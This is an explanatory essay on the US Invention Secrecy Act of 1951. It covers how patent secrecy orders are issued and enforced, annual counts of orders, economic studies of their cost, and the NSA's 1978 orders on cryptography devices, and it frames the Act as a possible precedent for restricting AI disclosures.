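# The Invention Secrecy Act and patent secrecy orders as a precedent for restricting AI disclosures

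## The law and how a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the United States government to withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The government does this through secrecy orders, which the Commissioner for Patents issues when a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security. An order can cover a privately owned invention developed without government funding. Some writers on AI risk cite the Act as a precedent for controlling AI research.

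A patent gives an inventor the sole right, for a limited term, to exclude others from making, using or selling the invention. In exchange, the government requires publication of what is new in it, according to *Patent Security Reviews*, a page from the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), the Pentagon office that coordinates military review of patent applications.

A state may want to suspend that bargain when the published description would help an enemy more than the product would. In 1950 the Navy's patent counsel gave Congress the example of a hull paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months instead of about six. He testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyze and copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it "is a book which tells the complete story." *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980),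 a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, recounts the example.

### From a wartime power to a permanent one

Congress first authorized invention secrecy during the First World War, and only for wartime. The Commissioner of Patents could withhold a patent until the war ended if he thought granting it might harm public safety or defense or help the enemy. In 1940 Congress removed the wartime condition and let him withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. In August 1941 it added criminal penalties and required a license to file abroad.

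The Army and Navy set up a joint patent board in August 1940 to advise the Commissioner, and its wartime policy was to impose a secrecy order when in doubt. The House Committee on Government Operations found that orders in force rose from 727 in mid-December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944. In September 1945 the Secretary of Commerce wrote that more than 12,000 orders had been issued, and that most of those still in force covered inventions with commercial as well as military uses. The Commissioner then issued a general rescinding order, effective November 30, 1945, which lifted 6,575 secrecy orders and left 799 in force at the end of the year.

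The number climbed again, to 3,435 by the end of July 1951. But Congress had tied the 1940 law to the duration of the Second World War, so a formal peace with Germany and Japan would have ended the power to impose secrecy and opened the files. President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949, and within three weeks the military patent board was describing a peacetime law as an "Urgent" item on the Defense Department's legislative program. A Pentagon patent adviser told a House hearing in 1951 that "the inventions with which you fight the next war are made during peacetime." The House passed the bill without debate that October, the Senate followed without a recorded vote, and Truman signed it on February 1, 1952.

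The House Committee on Government Operations complained in 1980 that Congress had never set down a rationale for secrecy in peacetime. The complaint was slightly harsh, since the 1951 House report on the bill made the same point as the patent adviser, though with little elaboration.

### From application to order

The Act is now codified at sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. Suppose a small company with no government contracts applies for a patent on a radar-absorbing coating.

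The application goes first to security screeners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) says that screeners check all applications, mainly against the category review list, in which the defense agencies describe technical data whose publication might do harm. They also use export-control lists. The category review list is mostly unpublished. *Invention Secrecy*, a page that Steven Aftergood maintains for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), offers the 1971 edition and a redacted one from 2009, and FAS noted in 2018 that the government had not released its current criteria. An edition from 1950 had 14 pages and 19 subject groups, and a revision that December explicitly listed cryptography and secret inks.

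The screeners apply a legal test from the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* (section 181). They consider whether publishing the application or granting the patent "might, in the opinion of the Commissioner of Patents, be detrimental" to national security. If so, the Commissioner must let the defense agencies inspect the application. Section 181 names the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role has passed to the Department of Energy, and the President can designate others. Presidents added the Justice Department in 1953 and the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Within the Pentagon, DTSA circulates the application electronically to the military services and other defense agencies, then returns a collective recommendation.

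Everyone who inspects the application must sign a dated acknowledgment for the file, because the Patent Office ordinarily keeps pending applications confidential, even from the rest of the government. At the 1951 hearing, Representative Edwin Willis found it odd that a law to protect secrets would begin by showing them to more people. A patent lawyer replied that only a defense expert could judge whether the invention mattered.

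The agency must then conclude that publication "would be detrimental to the national security." This is a stricter test than the screeners applied, since "might" was enough for a referral. Once the agency notifies the Commissioner of Patents of that opinion, the Commissioner "shall order that the invention be kept secret" and must withhold both publication and the patent.

The word "shall" leaves the Commissioner no choice. His only real discretion comes earlier, in deciding which applications to refer to the agencies. Under the laws of 1917 and 1940, the Commissioner judged for himself whether disclosure would be harmful, and he "may" act on that judgment but did not have to. The 1951 Act gave that judgment to the agencies. The House Committee on Government Operations wrote that the Patent Office "waits table for invention secrecy" and can do little more than tell an agency that the invention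 is already in print. The committee suggested that Congress consider letting the Commissioner refuse a request, but the current text of section 181 does not give him that power.

The section also does not define "detrimental" or set a threshold for harm. Section 188 allows agency heads to delegate the decision, and by 1980 they had delegated it to officials well below them. What counts as harm has also changed. The Navy later patented an improved anti-barnacle paint without a secrecy order and advertised it to commercial licensees.

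The process is shorter when the government has a property interest in the invention, which is often the case when a government employee or contractor made it. The head of the interested agency only has to believe that publication "might" be detrimental, and the Commissioner must then issue the order. The radar coating in the example is entirely privately owned, so an order on it would be called a John Doe order, after the military patent board's nickname for inventors outside the defense community.

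### What an order forbids

The agency has to find only that publication through the patent system would cause harm, but the resulting order covers the invention itself. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a section of the manual for patent examiners, says that the order restricts disclosure "in any form" and extends to any other application containing a significant part of the same subject matter. A journal article or conference talk would therefore breach the order, as a patent would.

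Unless the order permits it, the company cannot describe the coating to anyone who did not already know of it, including its own employees. If it has already told a US citizen in the United States, it must warn that person about the order and the penalties. If it has told a foreign national, it must not mention the order, and must instead report the person's name and the disclosure date to the USPTO.

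USPTO continues to examine an application while it is under a secrecy order. Under USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* (2013), examiners with security clearances judge patentability in the usual way, in a secure location. If the invention qualifies, USPTO notifies the owner and the sponsoring agency, but it cannot issue the patent and suspends the case until the order ends.

How tightly an order binds depends on its type:

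- A Type 1 order covers unclassified technical data under export control. The owner can still disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, including sales at home and, with any necessary export license, abroad. Complying with it amounts in practice to complying with export law.
- A Type 2 order covers information that is classified, or that meets the criteria for classification, where the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle the application like any other classified document.
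- A Type 3 order is the general ban. It covers cases that fit neither of the other types, and all orders that come from agencies outside the Defense Department. The owner can disclose nothing without the Commissioner's written consent, although many of these orders come with a permit that relaxes the ban.

If the Pentagon judged the coating sensitive enough to classify, the company would get a Type 3 order. According to USPTO, the government cannot classify information in which it has no property interest, so it forbids disclosure instead. The company would not have to follow the storage rules for classified documents, but it would need a permit to discuss the invention, even with people who hold clearances.

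### Duration, appeal and rescission

In peacetime an order lasts one year. The Commissioner must renew it for another year whenever the sponsoring agency notifies him that it has determined the national interest still requires secrecy, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime an order lasts until one year after hostilities end. During a national emergency declared by the President, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

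Congress argued over the yearly limit in 1951. M. O. Hayes, who had chaired the Navy section of the wartime patent board, asked it to drop the requirement. He calculated that with 3,000 orders in force, engineers who already had other jobs would have to re-examine ten a day. The American Patent Law Association's witness wanted a firm limit, calling peacetime secrecy orders "a drastic thing." The final Act kept the annual review but added the emergency clause, which made the review largely ineffective. Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, and the subcommittee's own counsel observed that annual review would not matter "for quite some time to come." That remained true until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations found that for 27 years orders could stand without anyone reconsidering them. The emergency clause remains in section 181, although the USPTO's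 manual describes only the one-year term.

An owner who objects must first petition for the order's removal, typically by showing that the order is futile because the information is already public. If the petition fails, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Section 181 provides no appeal to a court, and as of 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Short of removal, the owner can ask for a permit to disclose the invention to particular people, or offer to delete the sensitive passages if the application still explains the invention without them.

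The Commissioner can rescind an order only after the agencies that requested it report that publication would no longer be detrimental. In 1980 the military board's rules allowed any one service to request an order but required all three to agree before lifting it. The board's files show that a single member could block release decades earlier. In June 1949 the board received a petition to lift the order on an application by William Butement and two co-inventors, on the ground that corresponding patents had already appeared abroad. The members favored release by eight to one, but Army Ordnance objected and the order stayed in force until January 1959.

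### Filing abroad, penalties and compensation

The foreign filing license exists to stop inventors from avoiding a secrecy order by applying for a patent in another country first. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to file for a patent abroad. The requirement ends six months after the inventor files in the United States, provided no secrecy order is in place, and continues indefinitely for an inventor who never files there. Most applicants hardly notice the rule because USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses* (2022) treats every application on a US-made invention as a license request, which the office grants if the screeners don't flag the application. Under its rules, USPTO does not send the defense agencies applications on inventions made outside the United States, though a NATO agreement provides for reciprocal orders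 when an ally has already imposed secrecy.

Three penalties back these rules:

- If the owner discloses the invention or files abroad in breach of an order, the Commissioner may hold the invention abandoned. The owner then loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention.
- A person who files abroad without the required license cannot receive a US patent on the invention, and any patent already granted is invalid. The exception is an honest error over an invention that raised no security concern.
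- Criminal liability requires a willful act. Under section 186 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. A willful breach of the foreign filing rule carries the same sentence. Congress set these figures in August 1941, and the section still contains them.

The Act also promises compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. Owners can claim it only once USPTO tells them that the application would be allowable but for the order, so an owner whose invention proves unpatentable gets nothing. The owner applies to the agency that asked for the order. If they cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just compensation. The owner can sue for more, and the 75 percent limit does not apply to the court's award.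 The House committee called the promise of compensation "more illusory than real."

### No application, no order

Every step described so far requires a patent application. Under Section 181, the Commissioner refers applications to the agencies, the agencies inspect them, and the owner of an application may appeal a secrecy order. The section gives no one the power to search laboratories, read manuscripts or silence an inventor who has not applied for a patent. A provisional application, the preliminary filing that inventors use to secure an early filing date, is enough to bring an invention under review. An invention that its owner keeps as a trade secret, or publishes without applying for a patent, is not reviewed or restricted under the Act. Other laws, such as export controls, may still restrict it.

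The criminal penalty applies only to people who know of the order, so a second inventor who independently reaches the same result without having heard of the order remains free to publish.

Under the Act, a private inventor must therefore choose between publishing without patent protection and applying for a patent at the risk of a secrecy order, as the House Committee on Government Operations described in 1980. The government has faced a similar choice. In 1937 the Army Signal Corps decided not to file patent applications for two inventions by its cryptologist William Friedman because it considered them so important.

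Officials saw the weakness a decade before the Act. An unsigned paper of February 1941 in the patent board's files listed three ways around the 1940 law: file abroad, send a description abroad, or publish one in the United States before an order arrived. The foreign filing license it recommended dealt with the first. For the second, it proposed wider export controls on unpublished technical documents, but it offered no remedy for the third. The paper said that controlling the export of material already available to the public seemed like indirect control of the press, and it concluded that full control of technical information could not even be approached "except by complete censorship."

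## How many orders there are and what they cost

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Steven Aftergood obtains the counts from the USPTO under the Freedom of Information Act and posts them by federal fiscal year in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | John Doe orders among them | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
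|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The total keeps growing because agencies renew most orders and lift few. Over these five years they obtained 674 new orders and lifted 81. They also lifted 81 in fiscal 2006 alone, when the Federation of American Scientists reported 4,942 orders in force. The 2024 total is well above the 1993 total of 5,909.

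Figures for fiscal 2025 rest on weaker sources. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, puts the total at 6,543, with 18 new John Doe orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since, gives the same two numbers and adds 102 new orders and 30 rescissions. Neither cites a USPTO table, but the official 2024 total plus the new orders, minus the rescissions, does equal 6,543. If the figures are right, new orders fell back sharply after 2024.

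These numbers are small compared with the number of patent applications. USPTO (2026) told a congressional committee that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. At that volume, the 2024 orders covered roughly one application in 1,300. The often-quoted figure of 600,000 applications a year would make it one in 1,700. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications from 2005 to 2015, or about one in 5,000, and a rate of about one in 25 during the Second World War.

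### The rise in 2024

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, and the Navy and Air Force accounted for most of the increase. The Navy sponsored 168, up from 55, and the Air Force 113, up from 43. DTSA, which had sponsored three orders in the previous four years combined, sponsored 46. The National Security Agency (NSA) sponsored two, its first in the period. Nine orders originated abroad.

Every type of Defense Department order became more common. Type 1 orders, which amount to export control, rose from 84 to 145, and Type 3 orders, the general ban, rose from 26 to 102. Type 2 orders, which cover classified matter, rose most steeply, from 8 to 94, not counting the nine of foreign origin. The owners subject to those 94 orders already had security agreements with the Defense Department. USPTO does not explain the rise in its table, but it could reflect more sensitive work by contractors or reviewers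 clearing a backlog.

The table lists no John Doe orders for 2024. If that figure is right, the whole increase came from inventions in which the government had a property interest. But the John Doe count went from 29 to 1 to 25 to 0 in successive years, so a single zero is weak evidence that agencies have stopped restricting private inventors.

Private inventors used to receive a larger share of new orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) counted 21 John Doe orders among the 139 new ones in fiscal 2013. Its 2016 notice reported 49 of 121, and its notice for fiscal 2018 reported 43 of 85, just over half. John Doe orders were still nearly half of new orders in 2020 and 2021. At least 10 of the 21 in 2020 must have been Type 1, which is a mild form, because only 11 orders that year were of any other kind.

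### Which technologies the orders cover

The inventions stay sealed, so public evidence of their subject matter comes from old category review lists and from patents that the USPTO issued after agencies lifted the orders.

The 1971 list is the latest edition that outsiders can read in full. Most of it concerns weapons and military equipment. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026), a law review note, cites entries for chemical warfare agents, noise devices for psychological warfare, and inflatable boats. A catch-all entry covers any weapons system whose components would bring about "a unique result or results." The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2010 that the list also included solar generators more than 20 percent efficient and energy conversion systems more than 70 to 80 percent efficient. Inventions in the listed categories were reviewed but did not necessarily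 receive a secrecy order.

The USPTO refused a request for the current list around 2010. The government released the 2009 edition but redacted nearly everything except group headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply," which match those of 1971. Nestor compares it with a 2008 list that the United Kingdom released almost in full, and argues that the United States could warn inventors in similar detail. The usual reply is the "mosaic theory," which holds that an adversary can assemble harmless-looking fragments into something useful. That is a reason to withhold some entries, but a weak reason to withhold nearly all of them when a close ally has released most of its own list.

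No public record shows artificial intelligence on any edition of the list, or a secrecy order on an AI system. The nearest entry to software that researchers have noted is "computer-aided design," on the 1971 list (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024, *Do patents enable disclosure?*). The censored passages would hide any newer entry, so the lack of a public record is little evidence of whether the list covers AI.

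The same three economists identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had spent time under secrecy orders. Many of the most common patent classes had obvious military uses, including directional radio systems, ammunition, explosives and antennas. The sample can't include inventions whose orders are still in force, which may well be more sensitive.

### Whether secrecy holds, and what it costs other inventors

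Gross's study of the Second World War is the best evidence on whether orders keep knowledge out of public view. He used agency records to identify 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 wartime orders. As a rough measure of new ideas, he took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and traced their use in other patents and in books Google has scanned.

Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in print than words from other new patents. That year, the Commissioner lifted most of the orders, and use of the secret patents' words jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. Words from applications that officials had reviewed but left open showed no similar jump in books. Gross concludes that the orders were relatively effective. But other wartime security controls operated at the same time, and a method based on published words can't detect espionage.

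The mass rescission also let Gross study how secrecy affected later invention, because an application from 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one from 1945 might spend only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, and used citations in later patents as a sign that someone had built on the invention or worked on something similar. Among patents whose owners had no contracts with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 applications were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. He found no effect among the office's contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

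The gap was largest among inventions of the next few years and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work rather than a permanent loss of knowledge. His citation data are incomplete because the USPTO began printing citations on patents only in 1947.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri tested the 1951 Act itself, in ordinary years, using normal publication as the baseline. Because nobody can cite an invention that is still secret, they looked at the earlier, public patents on which the secret inventions had built. If a secrecy order interrupts a line of research, those earlier patents should receive fewer new citations while the order is in force.

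The study matched each patent that had led to a secret invention with similar patents that had led to a non-secret one. The matched patents had the same technical class, application year and number of citations up to the date of the order. The main sample covered only orders lasting more than three years, and had 505 patents with a secret successor and 1,244 controls.

Patents with a secret successor gained 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy period, a drop of about 41 percent relative to the whole-sample average of 3.31. The drop was 45 percent when the count ran to five years after the secret patent was published, so publication did not reverse the loss. A statistical model better suited to count data gave a smaller drop of 29 percent, and stricter matching gave 50 percent. A measure based on the similarity of patent texts rather than citations gave a result in the same direction.

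In an especially persuasive check, de Rassenfosse and colleagues ran the analysis on orders lasting less than a year, and the effect disappeared. Such short orders should have made no difference, because the USPTO in those years published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took about two years.

The study has no data on inventions that companies kept as trade secrets, and some of the missing follow-on work may itself be under secrecy orders. Citations also fell clearly among companies that did no research for the Defense Department and so had less reason to expect an order, which suggests that the decline was not only in patenting. Because the study compares matched groups, an unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result.

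Together, the two studies give good reason to think that secrecy orders slow the spread of knowledge within the patent system. The government intends this effect, but it also hinders other inventors. Neither study shows how much a foreign military would have gained from publication, or whether it learned the secret some other way. De Rassenfosse and colleagues did not count citations from foreign patents.

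### What it costs the owner

Gross also measured how the orders affected the firms that received them. He compared the firms' patenting in five-year periods before and after the war, and tested whether the change varied with the share of their wartime applications that had been ordered secret. Firms with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and firms without wartime research contracts, some of which stopped patenting altogether for a time.

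Patent records alone can't show whether these firms invented less or kept more of their inventions secret. Gross leans toward the first explanation, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more strongly among large firms. His evidence for lost sales comes from a single chemical company, Du Pont. He searched its product catalogs for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they appeared as often as terms from the other patents.

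The Act provides compensation for such losses, but the owner has to prove what the invention would have earned had the order not kept it off the market. In *Constant v. United States*, the Court of Claims accepted in 1980 that lost financing, lost licenses and blocked demonstrations could support a claim, according to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a page by the law firm Sierra IP Law. After a trial, the inventor still recovered nothing because the evidence of damage was speculative.

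Owners can't avoid this burden by bringing a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that the Act's compensation section is the only remedy.

Secrecy also complicates the lawsuit. An owner who first asks the agency for compensation can sue while the order is in force, but one who goes straight to court must wait until the order ends and the patent issues. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an appeals court allowed a closed hearing on an invention that was still secret, provided the hearing carried no serious risk of exposing military secrets. But as Nestor explains, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out or end the case, and it is likely to succeed when the claim would require showing the owner new classified information.

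Inventors who seek compensation can also face long delays. The inventors in *Damnjanovic v. Department of the Air Force* applied in 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sought compensation for the secrecy order that followed, and in 2015 a federal court in Michigan was still ruling on the Air Force's preliminary objections to parts of their case.

G. W. Schulz of the Center for Investigative Reporting interviewed several inventors under secrecy orders for an April 2013 article. The Federation of American Scientists drew attention to the article because such stories rarely reach the public.

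### Overuse and oversight

Critics say agencies use this power too freely and answer to nobody. Aftergood asked in 2010 whether publishing an efficient solar cell could harm national security, or whether the opposite was closer to true. He said the system had "no discernible external review."

The case for the government is that it uses the power rarely, and largely on its own work. Most orders cover inventions that it paid for or otherwise has an interest in, as Aftergood himself acknowledges. Agencies also decline to restrict some inventions. In 2007 an inventor named Farag asked for a secrecy order on what he called a cheap, fast way to separate the uranium isotope used in bombs. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, and a court found the danger of someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" to support a lawsuit.

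The government has the stronger argument about the number of orders, with a reservation about 2016 to 2021, when private inventors received a large share of new orders. The criticism about oversight is harder to answer, because outsiders can't see the current criteria, the sealed inventions or the reasons for renewal, so they can't judge whether 6,471 orders is too many. Owners seldom contest their orders. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 for permission to disclose an invention or modify an order. Some owners are presumably content, especially contractors whose only customer is the military, but others may think a petition is hopeless.

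The initial screening is also quick. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, the union told a court in October 2025 that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each. The union was arguing that security work is a minor part of the office's job, and its figure of about 50 orders a year is lower than every annual count since 2021.

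The economic objection to secrecy orders gets stronger as their number grows. In August 1945, officials who ran the wartime program worried that a peacetime version would drive invention underground and slow technical progress. In 2012, the USPTO sought comments on an idea from the House of Representatives to extend secrecy to inventions important to "economic security," meaning that American firms should get the full benefit of their research. According to Gross, industry and lawyers' groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information, block sales of products that competitors could easily copy, and push research out of the patent system. Section 181 still does not list economic security as a ground for secrecy.

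## The cryptography orders of 1978 and the free-speech objection

In April 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one invented by a professor in Milwaukee and the other by a small group centered in Seattle. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had requested both orders. Neither lasted six months, but the dispute over them raised a constitutional question about free speech that remains open.

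Until the mid-1970s, governments did almost all serious work on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the ideas behind public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it, so the owner can publish the first key without letting anyone else read the messages. *Scientific American* described one such system, RSA, in August 1977, and its three inventors at MIT received 7,000 requests for their technical report. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on an internal NSA history, reports that the agency regarded the Diffie–Hellman method as classified, although it accepted that the two men had used no classified material.

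In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its publications on encryption might violate arms-export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The institute went ahead with a symposium on the subject that October, and the government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities.

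### George Davida's cipher device

George Davida, who taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, used a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant to develop a device to protect computers from intruders. As was normal at the university, he signed over his rights to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which applied for a patent in October 1977. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) used the dates to identify the likely patent, which describes a generator of key streams, the long sequences of digits that a cipher combines with a message to scramble it.

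The order reached Davida, one of his graduate students and the foundation on April 21, 1978. It imposed the usual ban on disclosure, with a fine or prison for violations. Howard Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, sent a colleague a copy of what must be this order, judging by the university and the timing. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) also enclosed a permit that allowed disclosure to federal officials and to a minimum number of people "of known loyalty and discretion" working on the invention for the government. A university official told Congress that the order gave no reason for secrecy, no end date and no method of appeal.

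Davida could hardly have complied in full. He told a House subcommittee in 1980 that he first heard of the order by telephone, while several students in his office listened. The department secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a proposal to the NSF. The order required him to report who had received the work, which would have drawn his colleagues into the case. He also worried about having to prove that he was not the source of a leak.

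According to Bremer, the foundation did not use the formal procedure for lifting an order. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the director of the NSF for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and newspapers across the country carried it within days. On June 15 Davida received a one-paragraph notice rescinding the order.

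Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director the previous summer, told the journal *Science* that the order was a bureaucratic mistake. The material had already appeared in the open literature. A middle manager had been able to request secrecy, and the agency had no internal way to challenge the decision. Inman said that after the publicity he set up a senior committee to review such requests, and it found this one unwarranted.

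The House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the new procedure but refused to excuse the order as "a well-meaning mid-level blunder," because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible. It also questioned whether the NSA should have seen the application. In the committee's reading, when one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for an order. The NSF had paid for this research, but neither Congress nor the courts had settled whether the limited rights the government acquires through a grant amount to a property interest.

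### The Seattle voice scrambler

Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller applied on October 20, 1977 for a patent on a device that scrambled conversations over telephones and citizens band radios. According to Time, they called it the "phasorphone," and it cost about $100, far less than similar devices on the market. The magazine reported that the NSA offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they declined both. The agency obtained a secrecy order on their application at about the same time as the order on Davida's.

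NSA officials disagreed about whether the scrambler, which used spread-spectrum techniques to distribute a signal across a wide band of frequencies, was dangerous. Neither the research directorate nor the office responsible for protecting US communications wanted to classify it, according to a declassified NSA history quoted by the commenter on Schneier on Security. Howard Rosenblum, who headed that office, argued that so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door." The operations directorate disagreed, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security."

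Inman told *Science* that this application had gone through the new review procedure. But he also said he created the procedure after the publicity about Davida, and the two orders came at nearly the same time, so his statements are hard to reconcile. If the application did go through the additional review, the review did not protect the inventors, because Inman resolved the disagreement in favor of secrecy.

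The inventors hired a lawyer and a publicist. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of a plan "to limit the privacy of the American people." The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. The House committee recorded no official reason for the reversal. Inman complained to its subcommittee that the affair had helped market the device, since buyers could conclude that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

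### The NSA's case for control

In January 1979 Inman broke with the NSA's policy of public silence and explained its concerns in a speech. He feared that foreign governments would learn from published research that their ciphers were weak, or would adopt stronger ones, so the United States would lose intelligence. He also feared that academics would independently discover and publish principles on which American systems relied. Cipher equipment stays in service for a long time, so such a discovery could do lasting damage. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the government still used some machines from shortly after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing codes to last through 2030.

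Inman said the government had few legal powers to deal with these dangers, since the Invention Secrecy Act could not help with work that was already public or that nobody tried to patent. He suggested that any new restriction on publishing technical information should cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information." The government would have to prove the need for secrecy and obtain a court's approval, and it would fully and promptly compensate anyone who lost money. Of these safeguards, the Invention Secrecy Act contains only compensation, and in a weaker form. The NSA tried to get a new law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the bill was "dead on arrival," according to the agency's own history.

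Hellman argued that weak civilian encryption would give the United States little intelligence, because most countries outside the developing world already had secure equipment and the rest were catching up. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could break only 4 percent of the traffic it intercepted. The United States was also the most computerized country, so it had the most to lose if its own communications were easy to read.

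Outsiders could not check these claims because the NSA's evidence was secret. But Inman weakened the case for the two orders when he told the House subcommittee that public researchers had not yet produced an idea that was new to the government. He said much of the agency's worry was about what the same people might achieve in ten years. That worry may justify watching a field, but it is a poor reason to silence the inventors of two existing devices.

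Inman later moved much closer to Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption had spread more slowly than he expected and had done less harm to intelligence than he feared. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies and the government.

### Congress and voluntary review

In December 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations reported that efforts to restrict civilian cryptography "pose enormous questions of constitutional validity." It found no law that gave the NSA authority over research in the field, but it commended the agency for reducing its number of secrecy orders. Inman had testified that the NSA rescinded 62 in one recent year and had only seven left.

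The committee asked Congress to state why the government needed invention secrecy in peacetime. It wanted a more demonstrable standard of harm than "detrimental," better compensation, and a rule that agency heads must either request orders personally or submit their requests for review. Congress did not change the core of the Act, including the vague standard and the power to delegate.

The NSA also influenced research without secrecy orders. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the subcommittee that the agency had caused authors to withhold three articles in three years. One was his own paper on how the Poles had solved Germany's Enigma cipher machine before the Second World War. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his research, because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman objected, fearing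 that the NSA might classify his results. The NSF then approved the grant but required him to submit potentially classifiable findings for review and delay publication for up to 60 days in the meantime.

Researchers and the NSA tried to agree on a more open arrangement through the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education formed in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, and Davida's former chancellor chaired the first meeting. The general counsel suggested that the group start by assuming that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. The members had no security clearances, so they had to take this on faith.

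The group considered compulsory review of manuscripts but rejected it, partly because members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly, explaining any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from its applications, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

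By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. Wallerstein notes that the agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. He also argues that the system might not suit other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had the expertise to judge them.

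Inman recalled that voluntary review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The early results show that cooperation was possible in a small field. But because they come from authors willing to take part, they provide little evidence of how the system would have handled an author determined to publish a major discovery.

### Are secrecy orders constitutional?

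A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, and the government bears a heavy burden to justify one. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that the government had not met that burden when it sought to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy in Vietnam.

A John Doe order closely resembles a prior restraint. An executive agency forbids private inventors to describe their own work, under threat of prison, before any judge has considered whether disclosure would be dangerous. The inventors may never have had access to government secrets or promised to keep any. Aftergood (2007), in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*, called these orders "a constitutional anomaly."

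The Justice Department reached a similar conclusion about related arms-export rules, which could require government approval before scientists published work on cryptography. In May 1978, three weeks after Davida received his order, its Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on ideas developed by private researchers. It added that a review requirement might be valid if it had procedural safeguards and precise guidelines.

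This opinion's reasoning raises doubts about the Act, which offers no court review of an order and relies on the undefined word "detrimental," though the opinion did not decide whether secrecy orders were lawful. Inman rejected the opinion and said the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department did too.

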